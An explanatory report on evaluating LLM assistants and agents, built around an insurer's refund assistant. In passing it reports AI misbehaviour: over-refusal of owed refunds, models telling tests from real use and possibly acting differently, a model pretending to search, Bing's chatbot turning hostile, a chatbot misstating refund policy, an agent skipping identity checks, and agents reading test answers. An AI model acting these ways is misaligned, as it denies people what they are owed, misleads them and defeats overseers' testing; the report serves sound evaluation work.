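The insurer will not launch the assistant if it bases even one refund on another customer's records. To set a limit for other wrong decisions, the insurer asks experienced staff to work through the same 150 accounts. They get three wrong, so the assistant can go live only if its error rate is no higher than 2%.

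### Repairing and rerunning

In the first run the assistant passes the hard gate but makes 36 wrong decisions, or 8%. Nearly all are refunds to customers whose late February payment appeared in March. A component test shows that the application gives the model the date each payment arrived but not the month it was for. When a tester adds the month by hand, most of the errors disappear. The fault is in the ordinary code that assembles the text, so replacing the model would have been expensive and would not have fixed it.

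The programmer adds the month. To be safe, she also adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to give refunds only when it is certain. The second run is better overall, but the assistant now refuses more customers who are owed money. She removes the extra line, keeps the month, and runs all the tests again.

| Type of account | Correct decision | Runs | Wrong at first | Wrong with month and extra line | Wrong with month only |
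|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium taken twice | Refund one payment | 180 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Late February payment beside March's | No refund | 180 | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Incomplete records | Pass to staff | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All accounts | | 450 | 36 (8.0%) | 14 (3.1%) | 7 (1.6%) |

The final version meets the 2% limit. However, the programmer has adjusted the assistant three times using these accounts, so it may now handle them better than it handles others. SoftServe suspected that the hospital's prompt might fit its examples too closely. The insurer can guard against this by holding back some accounts for a final test. The original accounts then become a regression test. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after a significant change to the model, system prompt or connected systems, running a smaller selection at regular reviews, and adding cases when users report problems that the tests did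 not cover.

Of the 19 practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues, 17 had collected test results that they could not turn into improvements, a problem the researchers call the *results-actionability gap*. Some results are too vague to act on. A young Black woman found one chatbot patronising, which its makers had not noticed, and they could not tell whether to change its tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the course of the conversation. A precise score can be just as hard to act on if the fault could lie in the prompt, the retrieval, the model or a combination of them. One practitioner said that when problems were found late, colleagues released the product anyway and promised to deal with them afterwards.

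The researchers suggest changing one thing at a time and recording the effect, as the insurer's programmer eventually did. They also advise teams to write down, before building each component, how it is most likely to fail, how they would detect the failure and what they could adjust. This advice would have helped in many of the cases they describe, but it will not solve every one. Two components can each work well alone and fail together, and a team that changes only one at a time may never find the combination.

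### What teams do in practice

Few teams appear to carry out the whole procedure. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews of 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark set, meaning a collection of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes. Of the other five teams, one built its set from scratch with expert labels and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

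The same study surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or pilot use. Among the 31 people who answered the question about checking methods, 74% (23 people) relied on human checking, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on rules. The study recruited respondents largely through conferences, an online course and professional networks, and even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The figures therefore show little more than that human checking is common among such teams.

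"Human checking" also covers two different activities. Some experts help create test cases and mark results before release. Others approve each of the agent's suggestions while it is in use, as when engineers carry out the repairs that an agent recommends. Approval can stop a bad action, but the company does not learn from it how the agent would behave without approval. The insurer also could not afford to have staff approve every conversation. At two minutes each, 20,000 conversations a day would take 667 hours, the work of more than 80 full-time staff.

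Some teams use an LLM judge to decide which answers people should review. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team with a judge also had human reviewers, who checked the answers to which the judge assigned low confidence and a random sample of the rest. In the survey, about 12 of the 16 respondents who used judges combined them with human checking, which suggests that the practice is not universal.

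The teams worked without benchmark sets partly because regulated fields had little public data, and gathering and labelling their own could take months. Some agents also differed so much from client to client that one set would not have suited them all. Feedback could also be slow. A team whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients.

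Many also limited what their agents could do. Of the surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served the company's own employees. One agent could only write bug reports for engineers to read. It may be reasonable to have no test set for a system like that. The insurer's assistant serves the public and moves money without approval, so the insurer cannot justify having no test set on the same grounds. The interviewed teams generally put correct output ahead of security and relied on such limits to keep their systems secure. A company that loosens the limits therefore has little evidence about what will happen.

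### The case for informal checks

Van der Maden and colleagues identified ten practices among the 19 people they interviewed. Four were ways of evaluating a product: user feedback (17 people), consulting experts (15), automated tests (13) and informal "vibe checks" (12), in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. Three concerned the design of tests, such as choosing criteria, and three were organisational, such as arguing for time and money. Only six people described documenting their methods for others to use. The researchers argue that informal, interpretive checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that others should support these checks rather than try to replace them. They disagree with earlier research, which treated testing by hand as a stopgap until better measures arrived.

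Practitioners give four reasons for relying on informal "vibe checks". First, a general-purpose model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular use. Second, outputs vary and reasonable people disagree about which are good, so there may be no correct answer to compare them with. Third, familiar measures produce numbers that don't help testers decide what to do next. Fourth, new testing tools can take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth. One practitioner called vibe checks "irreplaceable", and another described public benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for his product.

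The argument is convincing about how testing should begin, because nobody would have listed "patronising" as a measure before the woman who tried the chatbot used the word. Several interviewees also developed their impressions into more systematic tests. One noted what he liked and disliked in a model's writing until he had a list of qualities to check. Another tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses under different settings for users to rate.

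The study gives much weaker support for relying on informal checks alone. It recorded what interviewees said they did and did not measure whether products that had passed a vibe check worked well. Informal checking might be widespread because language models require it, or because teams lack time, money and training. The effort of learning new tools, one of the four reasons, supports the second explanation. Many interviewees were dissatisfied. Eleven had tried to make their methods reusable, and most of them had not got as far as they wanted.

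The hospital and the airport also had free-text outputs and no ready-made test. The hospital created a repeatable test by breaking each summary into facts that a script could check. At the airport, PRISM Eval and the airport's own team spent about 50 hours each on the hostile prompts, and the chatbot's developer spent roughly another week connecting the systems. Both organisations had help from specialist firms, which most of the interviewees did not, but neither had to wait for a new kind of measure. What looks necessary to a start-up may therefore reflect its limited resources.

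Informal checking is of limited use to the insurer, partly because it covers too few conversations to find rare faults reliably. A tester who tries 50 conversations has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. She would also miss that customers with Turkish names receive smaller goodwill payments. Refunds have a correct amount, and relying on her impression of the conversation can only make errors in that amount harder to notice.

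A tester's impression matters more for qualities such as tone, but she can still judge them methodically. A designer of a creative writing assistant told van der Maden and colleagues that she ran similar prompts for different characters, judged whether each line sounded like the character speaking, and recorded a score in an enormous spreadsheet. The scores were entirely subjective, but because she had written them down with the prompts, she could compare one version of a prompt with the next.

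## What a test score can prove

A test score can differ from an application's true failure rate because some conversations are marked wrongly or because the tests cover too few of them. Either error can make an application pass when it should fail. A team can estimate the size of both errors, and when failures are rare, they are often larger than the maximum failure rate allowed for a pass.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

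Suppose the insurer runs its LLM judge on 1,000 replies and the judge flags 80 of them, or 8%, for misdescribing what happened to a refund. To work back to the true failure rate, the insurer needs to know two things about the judge. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of bad replies that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of good replies that it clears. The flags are a mixture of bad replies caught and good replies wrongly accused:

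flagged rate = true rate × Se + (1 − true rate) × (1 − Sp)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a flagged rate of 8% means a true rate of 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Good replies | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| All replies | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

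Of the 80 flags, 48 (60%) are false. The judge rarely flags a good reply, but good replies outnumber bad ones by 24 to 1. It would flag about 5% of a flawless assistant's replies, so no assistant could reliably meet a 2% limit on the raw flagged rate.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval accounts for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which a team estimates from a *calibration set* of outputs that both people and the judge have marked. In one of the paper's examples, the calibration set needs about 200 outputs to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many outputs the judge marks.

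A ten-point interval is too wide for the insurer. If it calibrates the judge on 100 bad and 100 good replies, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives an interval from 0% to about 9%. Increasing the good replies to 1,000 narrows the interval to between about 1% and 7%. Adding good replies helps because most of the flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate. At a failure rate of 4%, the 60 replies that the insurer's claims handlers marked would contain only two or three bad ones, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

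The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by Se + Sp − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 0.75 for the insurer's judge and zero for a judge that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried the correction on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those marks with a single calibration set for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so no single calibration suited both. A different method, which calibrated the judge on each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

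Lee and colleagues showed that a calibration carries over to new data if the judge's accuracy depends only on whether an answer is correct. In Fiedler's biology results, it also depended on who wrote the answer. Other studies still assume that only correctness matters. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews and used them to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The insurer would be wise to recalibrate its judge whenever it changes the assistant's model or prompt, especially if it wants to know which of two versions is better.

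No correction works if the automated check flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated release gate passed all 100 simulated conversations, although a human reader confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the code that decided whether a conversation failed did not use these notes, only crashes and a few fixed checks. The study covers one product and deliberately difficult conversations, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. It still gives companies a reason to measure sensitivity at the gate that blocks a release, since the gate can pass conversations in which the judge found problems.

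### Choosing a judge

How often a judge agrees with people is a poor measure of how well it works when failures are rare. The judge is correct on 94.4% of the insurer's 1,000 replies, but a program that cleared every reply would be correct on 96%. On *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, the judge scores 0.51 and the program scores zero.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement with human experts exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points on a widely used set of chat answers. A judge with "85% agreement" had a kappa of about 0.48. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found no chance-corrected figure, such as kappa, in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents. It proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a similar scale, for scores that decide a release. A fixed minimum is awkward, though, because kappa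 depends on how common failures are. The insurer's judge, for example, would have a kappa of 0.75 if half the replies in the set were bad.

Some of a judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Earlier research summarised in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges comparing two answers tend to favour one position, longer answers and their own model's output. Norman and colleagues found that the preference for length had almost vanished in their 21 judges. The evidence on position is mixed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five LLM judges released in 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed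 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The studies used different judges and perhaps also pairs of different difficulty, which could matter because a judge that must choose between two equally good summaries has little to go on except their order.

Position does not matter when a judge marks one reply at a time, as the insurer's does, but style can still affect the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues also tested *typed decision models*, judges that are cheap to run and return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased, but both kinds of judge tended to err on the same prompts.

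Averaging several judges' ratings reduces their individual quirks but not the biases they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

### When people do the marking

Human reviewers disagree too, sometimes by enough to hide a real change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as delays, interruptions and sound quality. One reviewer worked on every batch, and a second marked about half of each batch from 21 May. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard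 deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread).

As a result, the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the five months. Zhang and Esposito measured the gap between the reviewers within each batch, where both were marking the same agent in the same period, and removed it from the batch averages. The adjusted score rose by 0.102 a month, and the first reviewer's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124.

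A single adjustment for reviewer strictness would have been too crude. Compared with the first reviewer, the second was 1.40 standard deviations harsher on delays but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure, and reported critical failures less often. The two agreed well on whether events occurred, such as the video freezing, but poorly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

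The improvement was probably real, since support tickets about interviews also fell, by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But the mix of candidates changed over the same months, so the agent may not have caused all of the improvement.

Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches. If one of the insurer's claims handlers marks all of April's replies and a stricter colleague marks all of May's, nobody can tell whether the assistant got worse. The same problem arises when a company replaces its LLM judge with a newer version.

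Careful reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with only eight in common.

### When no test fails

Suppose the insurer runs 300 independent tests for refunds based on another customer's records, marks them all correctly and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and less when *p* is higher. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence. At 20,000 conversations a day, there could still be up to 200 failures daily.

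The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, a shortcut called the *rule of three*.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 150 | 2% | 400 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The first row shows the minimum number of tests that IMDA suggests for a narrow topic. The failure rates in the table are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number of failures may be zero. But to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs about 30,000 tests with no failures.

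A test with a few failures leaves similar doubt. The assistant met its 2% limit with 7 wrong decisions in 450 runs, or 1.6%, but the 95% confidence interval is just under 1% to just over 3%. The limit was based on staff getting 3 of 150 accounts wrong, which is compatible with a true staff error rate of nearly 6%. The insurer can be confident that the repaired assistant is better than the first version, which was wrong 8% of the time, but not yet that its error rate is below 2%.

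Imperfect marking raises the limits further. Suppose people check every flag in the 300 tests and find no real failure. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1.2% if the judge catches 80% of failures, and about 5% if it catches only 20%.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. The insurer's 450 runs tested 150 accounts three times each. If the assistant always makes the same mistake on the same account, the repeats measure consistency but don't lower the limit, so 450 clean runs support a limit of 2% instead of 0.7%.

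Repeating a test many times with the same wording has a similar weakness. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

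The tests must also resemble real use. In the insurer's first run, the assistant wrongly paid 17% of customers whose late February payment appeared beside March's, but made few other mistakes. These customers made up 40% of the test, and the overall error rate was 8%. If they made 80% of real complaints, the overall error rate in real use would be about 14%. Even with the right mix of customers, a test can mislead if a program plays the customer. Caban cites research in which switching the model that simulated users changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

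Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and some may behave differently as a result. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

An overall limit on the failure rate does not apply to every group of customers. If 300 tests all pass but only 15 of them are in Portuguese, the failure rate for Portuguese speakers could still be 18%. The limit also does not cover attackers, who choose their inputs and can try again.

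A result also goes out of date. The interviewing agent's scores changed even between the updates its owner logged. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new scores, the uncertainty about its scores was as large as the biggest change they saw after an update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts.

### Forecasting rare failures

Marking 30,000 tests is expensive, so researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from small samples. A request that looks safe when tried once may still produce a bad answer one time in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for each request in a test set, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to words. It then takes the ten highest probabilities and converts each one, *p*, to a score, −log(−log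 *p*). For the riskiest requests, this score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst request in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method is useful for spotting a risk the original test missed, but it is too rough for a pass mark, because a tenfold error could mean 20 failures a day when the forecast was two. The small and large sets of requests also came from the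 same source, so the study did not test what happens when real users ask different things.

Later methods make failures more common in the sample, count them, and use the count to calculate the original rate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare a model before and after safety training and reverse the effect of the training until failures are frequent. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 marked outputs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation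 in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and concentrate the sampling on half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

All three methods need the model's internal activity or its full word probabilities, which the insurer does not get if it only exchanges text with a supplier's model. Angell et al. and Reichherzer et al. also studied fairly small open models and narrowly defined failures.

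Williams and colleagues use a simpler method that a company could copy. They take real conversations with an existing model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write it instead. They count the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with real use after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and several OpenAI models, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model, but they did better where a rate had really shifted.

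The worst forecast was of how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, mainly because the test set-up differed from the live system. The same LLM judges marked the replies before and after release, so a close match between the predicted and observed rates shows that the flagged rate was predictable, but not that it was correct.

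Once its assistant is live, the insurer could replay 30,000 past conversations (a day and a half of traffic) whenever it changes the model. It would need permission to use the conversations and realistic stand-ins for the payment system and customer files. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about three of the new replies would be bad. The judge would also flag about 1,500 good ones, and someone would have to read every flagged reply.

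## Testing for unexpected outcomes

Each kind of unexpected outcome needs a different test. An application can give an answer that its documents do not support, say something the company has prohibited, handle the same request well one day and badly the next, take a wrong action, or fail after someone changes the model or the prompt.

### Unsupported answers

An application that answers from company documents should say only what those documents support. To test this, IMDA recommends splitting each answer into short claims and checking each claim against the text that the application retrieved. The *grounding score* is the share of claims that the text supports. A language model usually does both steps, so its errors affect the score.

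Suppose a customer asks what she would get back if she cancelled her car insurance in June. The search returns last year's cancellation clause. Under that clause, customers may cancel at any time, the insurer refunds the premium for the unused days less a €25 fee, and anyone who has made a claim during the policy year gets no refund. This year's clause is the same except that the fee is €35. Under a separate clause, which the search missed, the insurer must pay within 14 days. The assistant replies: "You can cancel at any time. We refund your premium for the unused days, less a €25 fee. The money will reach you within five days."

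| Claim in the answer | In the retrieved text? | True under the current policy? |
|---|---|---|
| She can cancel at any time | Yes | Yes |
| The insurer refunds the premium for the unused days | Yes | Yes, unless she has claimed this year |
| The fee is €25 | Yes | No, it is €35 |
| The money arrives within five days | No | No, the insurer promises 14 |

The retrieved text supports three of the reply's four statements, so the grounding score is 75%. Only two are true, even if the second is read generously, so accuracy is 50%. A full answer would contain five statements, including the exception for customers who have made a claim. The reply has two of them, so it is 40% complete. The wrong fee doesn't lower the grounding score because the model correctly repeated an outdated document.

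To find the cause, the insurer tests retrieval separately. A tester lists the passages that a question needs, runs only the search, and measures what share of those passages it finds (*recall*) and what share of its results are needed (*precision*). In this case, recall is zero out of two. The tester then gives the model the two correct passages by hand. If the assistant now gives €35 and 14 days, better retrieval would fix both errors. If it still leaves out the exception, which was in the clause originally retrieved, the problem is in how the model writes the answer. IMDA suggests improving recall first, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, the search may be returning too much.

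Singapore Airlines had its public search assistant tested in a similar way. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a set of 2,800 questions. A language model generated about two thirds of them, and the rest were the airline's own test questions with misspellings and synonyms added. Resaro first compared the claims in each answer with those in a correct answer, then measured grounding and retrieval to see where errors arose. It lists two future improvements that would matter to the insurer: asking each question several times, and giving important claims more weight, since a simple count treats "you can cancel at any time" as equal to "you will get nothing if you have claimed".

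The assistant also needs to decline to answer when the documents do not contain the answer. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, generates questions from a knowledge base, removes the passage that answers each one, and records whether the application answers anyway. If the insurer removes the cancellation clause and the assistant still explains the fee, the assistant fails the test even if the figure happens to be right.

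### Who answers for a wrong statement

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case. A man flying to a family funeral asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for a refund within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused to pay the refund because its policy ruled out refunds after travel.

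A customer took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal over information from its chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that he should have checked the information elsewhere. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and awarded the customer damages. The decision does not bind courts in other countries, but a company would be unwise to rely on the same argument.

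Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline could have found the problem by measuring whether the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy. A simpler test, asking the chatbot about bereavement refunds and comparing its answer with the policy, would have been enough. A test set drawn from the airline's policy pages would probably have included that question, though one drawn from the most common customer questions might not have.

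### Unwanted and off-policy content

A company may not want its assistant to make certain statements, even if they are accurate. For example, the insurer might forbid the assistant to predict whether a claim will succeed, because customers would treat the prediction as a promise. Public test sets do not cover rules like this. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a public set with 100 prompts in each of 12 categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. It is a reasonable start for testing general harms, but the insurer has to write the prompts that test its own rules.

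For each rule, IMDA recommends a mix of openly improper, harmless and borderline messages. "Will you pay for my roof?" is openly improper because answering it would require a prediction, so the assistant should explain how the insurer assesses claims. "Does my policy cover storm damage?" is harmless, and the assistant should answer it. "My neighbour says you reject every first claim, so is it worth applying?" is borderline, so the team has to agree on what counts as an acceptable reply before marking the assistant's replies.

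The harmless messages matter especially to an insurer, whose customers routinely write about deaths, fires and injuries. A filter that works well on a public test set may block a widow reporting her husband's fatal accident. XSTest, a public test set for measuring over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as one asking how to make one's wife explode with laughter. But IMDA points out that an application with a narrow purpose may be right to decline many of these. The insurer would learn more from a few hundred real claim reports with the personal details removed.

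Testers can check some rules with a pass or fail, but others need a scale. When the testing firm AIDX examined a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, it scored each response on a scale from full refusal to full compliance with an improper request. Every refusal scores as safe on that scale, so testers also have to count refusals of legitimate questions.

If the assistant fails, the next step is often to examine the filter. Many filters give each message a risk score and block messages that score above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an abusive reply got through. If the reply scored 0.1, the filter does not detect that kind of abuse, and the insurer needs an additional filter. If it scored 0.65, lowering the threshold to 0.6 would block it. The team should then rerun the harmless messages, because a lower threshold will block more of those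 too.

Single-message tests can miss problems that develop over a long conversation. Shortly after Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, users found that it could become hostile or emotional in extended conversations, and it tried to persuade one user to leave his spouse. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The insurer could also set a limit, but it should first test some conversations that run to the planned limit.

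### Inconsistent results

An assistant that answers correctly once may not do so again. Researchers measure this consistency with *pass^k*, the share of tasks on which all *k* runs succeed. It is much stricter than the average success rate. If an assistant succeeds in 95% of runs and every task is equally hard, the chance that ten runs of a task all succeed is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Now suppose half the tasks never fail and the other half succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate is still 95%, but the chance of ten successes in a row is 100% for the first half and 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, for the second, which averages to 67%. A team therefore cannot calculate pass^k from the average success rate and has to run each task several times.

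Most of the insurer's customers ask about a refund once, so the number of wrong refunds in a day depends on the average success rate. Repeated success matters more if one job involves many similar steps, or if two customers with identical facts should get the same decision.

Repeated runs also help programmers fix mistakes by showing whether they are concentrated in a few accounts. In the insurer's refund test, the final version of the assistant ran three times on each of 150 accounts and made 7 wrong decisions in the 450 runs. The mistakes could have affected as many as seven accounts, in which case 143 (95.3%) passed all three runs, or as few as three, in which case 147 (98%) did. If only three accounts were affected, the programmer can look for what they have in common. If the mistakes were spread over seven, the assistant sometimes makes different decisions on the same complaint, and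 the accounts may have nothing unusual about them.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University propose a fuller framework with twelve measures in four parts, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They applied it to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, acting as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA tests how well a general assistant researches questions and works with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where 1 is the best possible score.

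| Part | How the researchers tested it | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| | Made tools fail at random | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, then compared that with the result | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Had an LLM judge look for broken rules in the record of each task | 0.67 to 0.99 |

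The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. With five runs per task, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome never varies. As a result, the least accurate agent, which completed 17% of its tasks, scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the other 14. Two agents that were right about half the time scored 0.55 and 0.67.

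Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents have become much more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from the scale, since an agent that fails most of its tasks can still score 0.69 and has little room to improve. The individual results are more useful to a company than this comparison. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a broader consistency score that also covers the steps and resources used. The model scored 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, so a company should not assume that a model that is consistent at one kind of work will be consistent at another.

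The predictability results also suggest a risk for companies that plan to have staff review only the cases an agent is unsure about. On τ-bench, nearly all the agents were severely overconfident, and most agents' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right results from wrong ones.

The newest evidence on consistency is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), which uses 544 questions that are easy for people. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that might change the names or the order of the clauses. The researchers, who work at Google, asked 18 models every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would pass a family, meaning that it would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single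 try, but they passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%.

If every question were equally hard, a model with the five leaders' average accuracy of 96.9% would pass only about 60% of families. The actual figure is much higher because failures cluster in certain questions, as in the 67% example above. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it got right in only some runs.

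These figures probably overstate how often a text-based assistant would fail. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The nine best models passed between 83% and 97% of the families without images. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than the five leading models achieved on a single try.

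### Wrong actions by agents

To test an agent's actions, a team needs a copy of the systems the agent acts on and a customer for it to talk to. A second language model usually plays the customer, following a script. An insurer's script might describe a customer who paid twice in March, wants one payment back, cannot find her policy number and gets annoyed if she has to repeat herself. Before each run, the test software resets the copied database. The agent and the simulated customer then talk until the matter is settled.

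The simplest way to mark the run is to compare the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. There should be one new refund of €42 to the right account, and everything else should be unchanged. This check is objective and doesn't penalise an agent for completing the task in an unusual way. If it covers the whole database, it also catches side effects, such as an unrequested change to the customer's address.

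An AI agent can make a serious mistake even when the final database is entirely correct. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that makes the right booking change but skips the identity check because the caller has mentioned a booking reference. No harm results because the caller is the real customer, but an impostor who guessed a reference could also get a booking changed. Checking the final data would also fail to show that an agent had read the wrong customer's file or told the customer something false.

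The tester therefore has to check the steps as well. Requiring one exact sequence would fail too many good runs. In the Princeton tests, agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for using the same kinds of action from run to run, but only 0.58 to 0.78 for performing them in the same order. It is better to write rules that every acceptable run must satisfy. For the insurer, the rules could require the agent to open a file only after the identity check, open only this customer's file, and call the refund tool no more than once. Ordinary code can check these rules using the record of tool calls.

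Rabanser and colleagues had an LLM judge read the full records of the airline conversations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. Serious violations were rare, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. This suggests the insurer is right to put most of its effort into refund amounts.

The test itself may be faulty. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On GAIA, they found that agents could get the correct answers from a file in the test environment or from public websites, so they blocked both. The insurer should store its expected decisions where the assistant cannot read them, and should use more than one model to play the customer.

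### The PocketOS deletion

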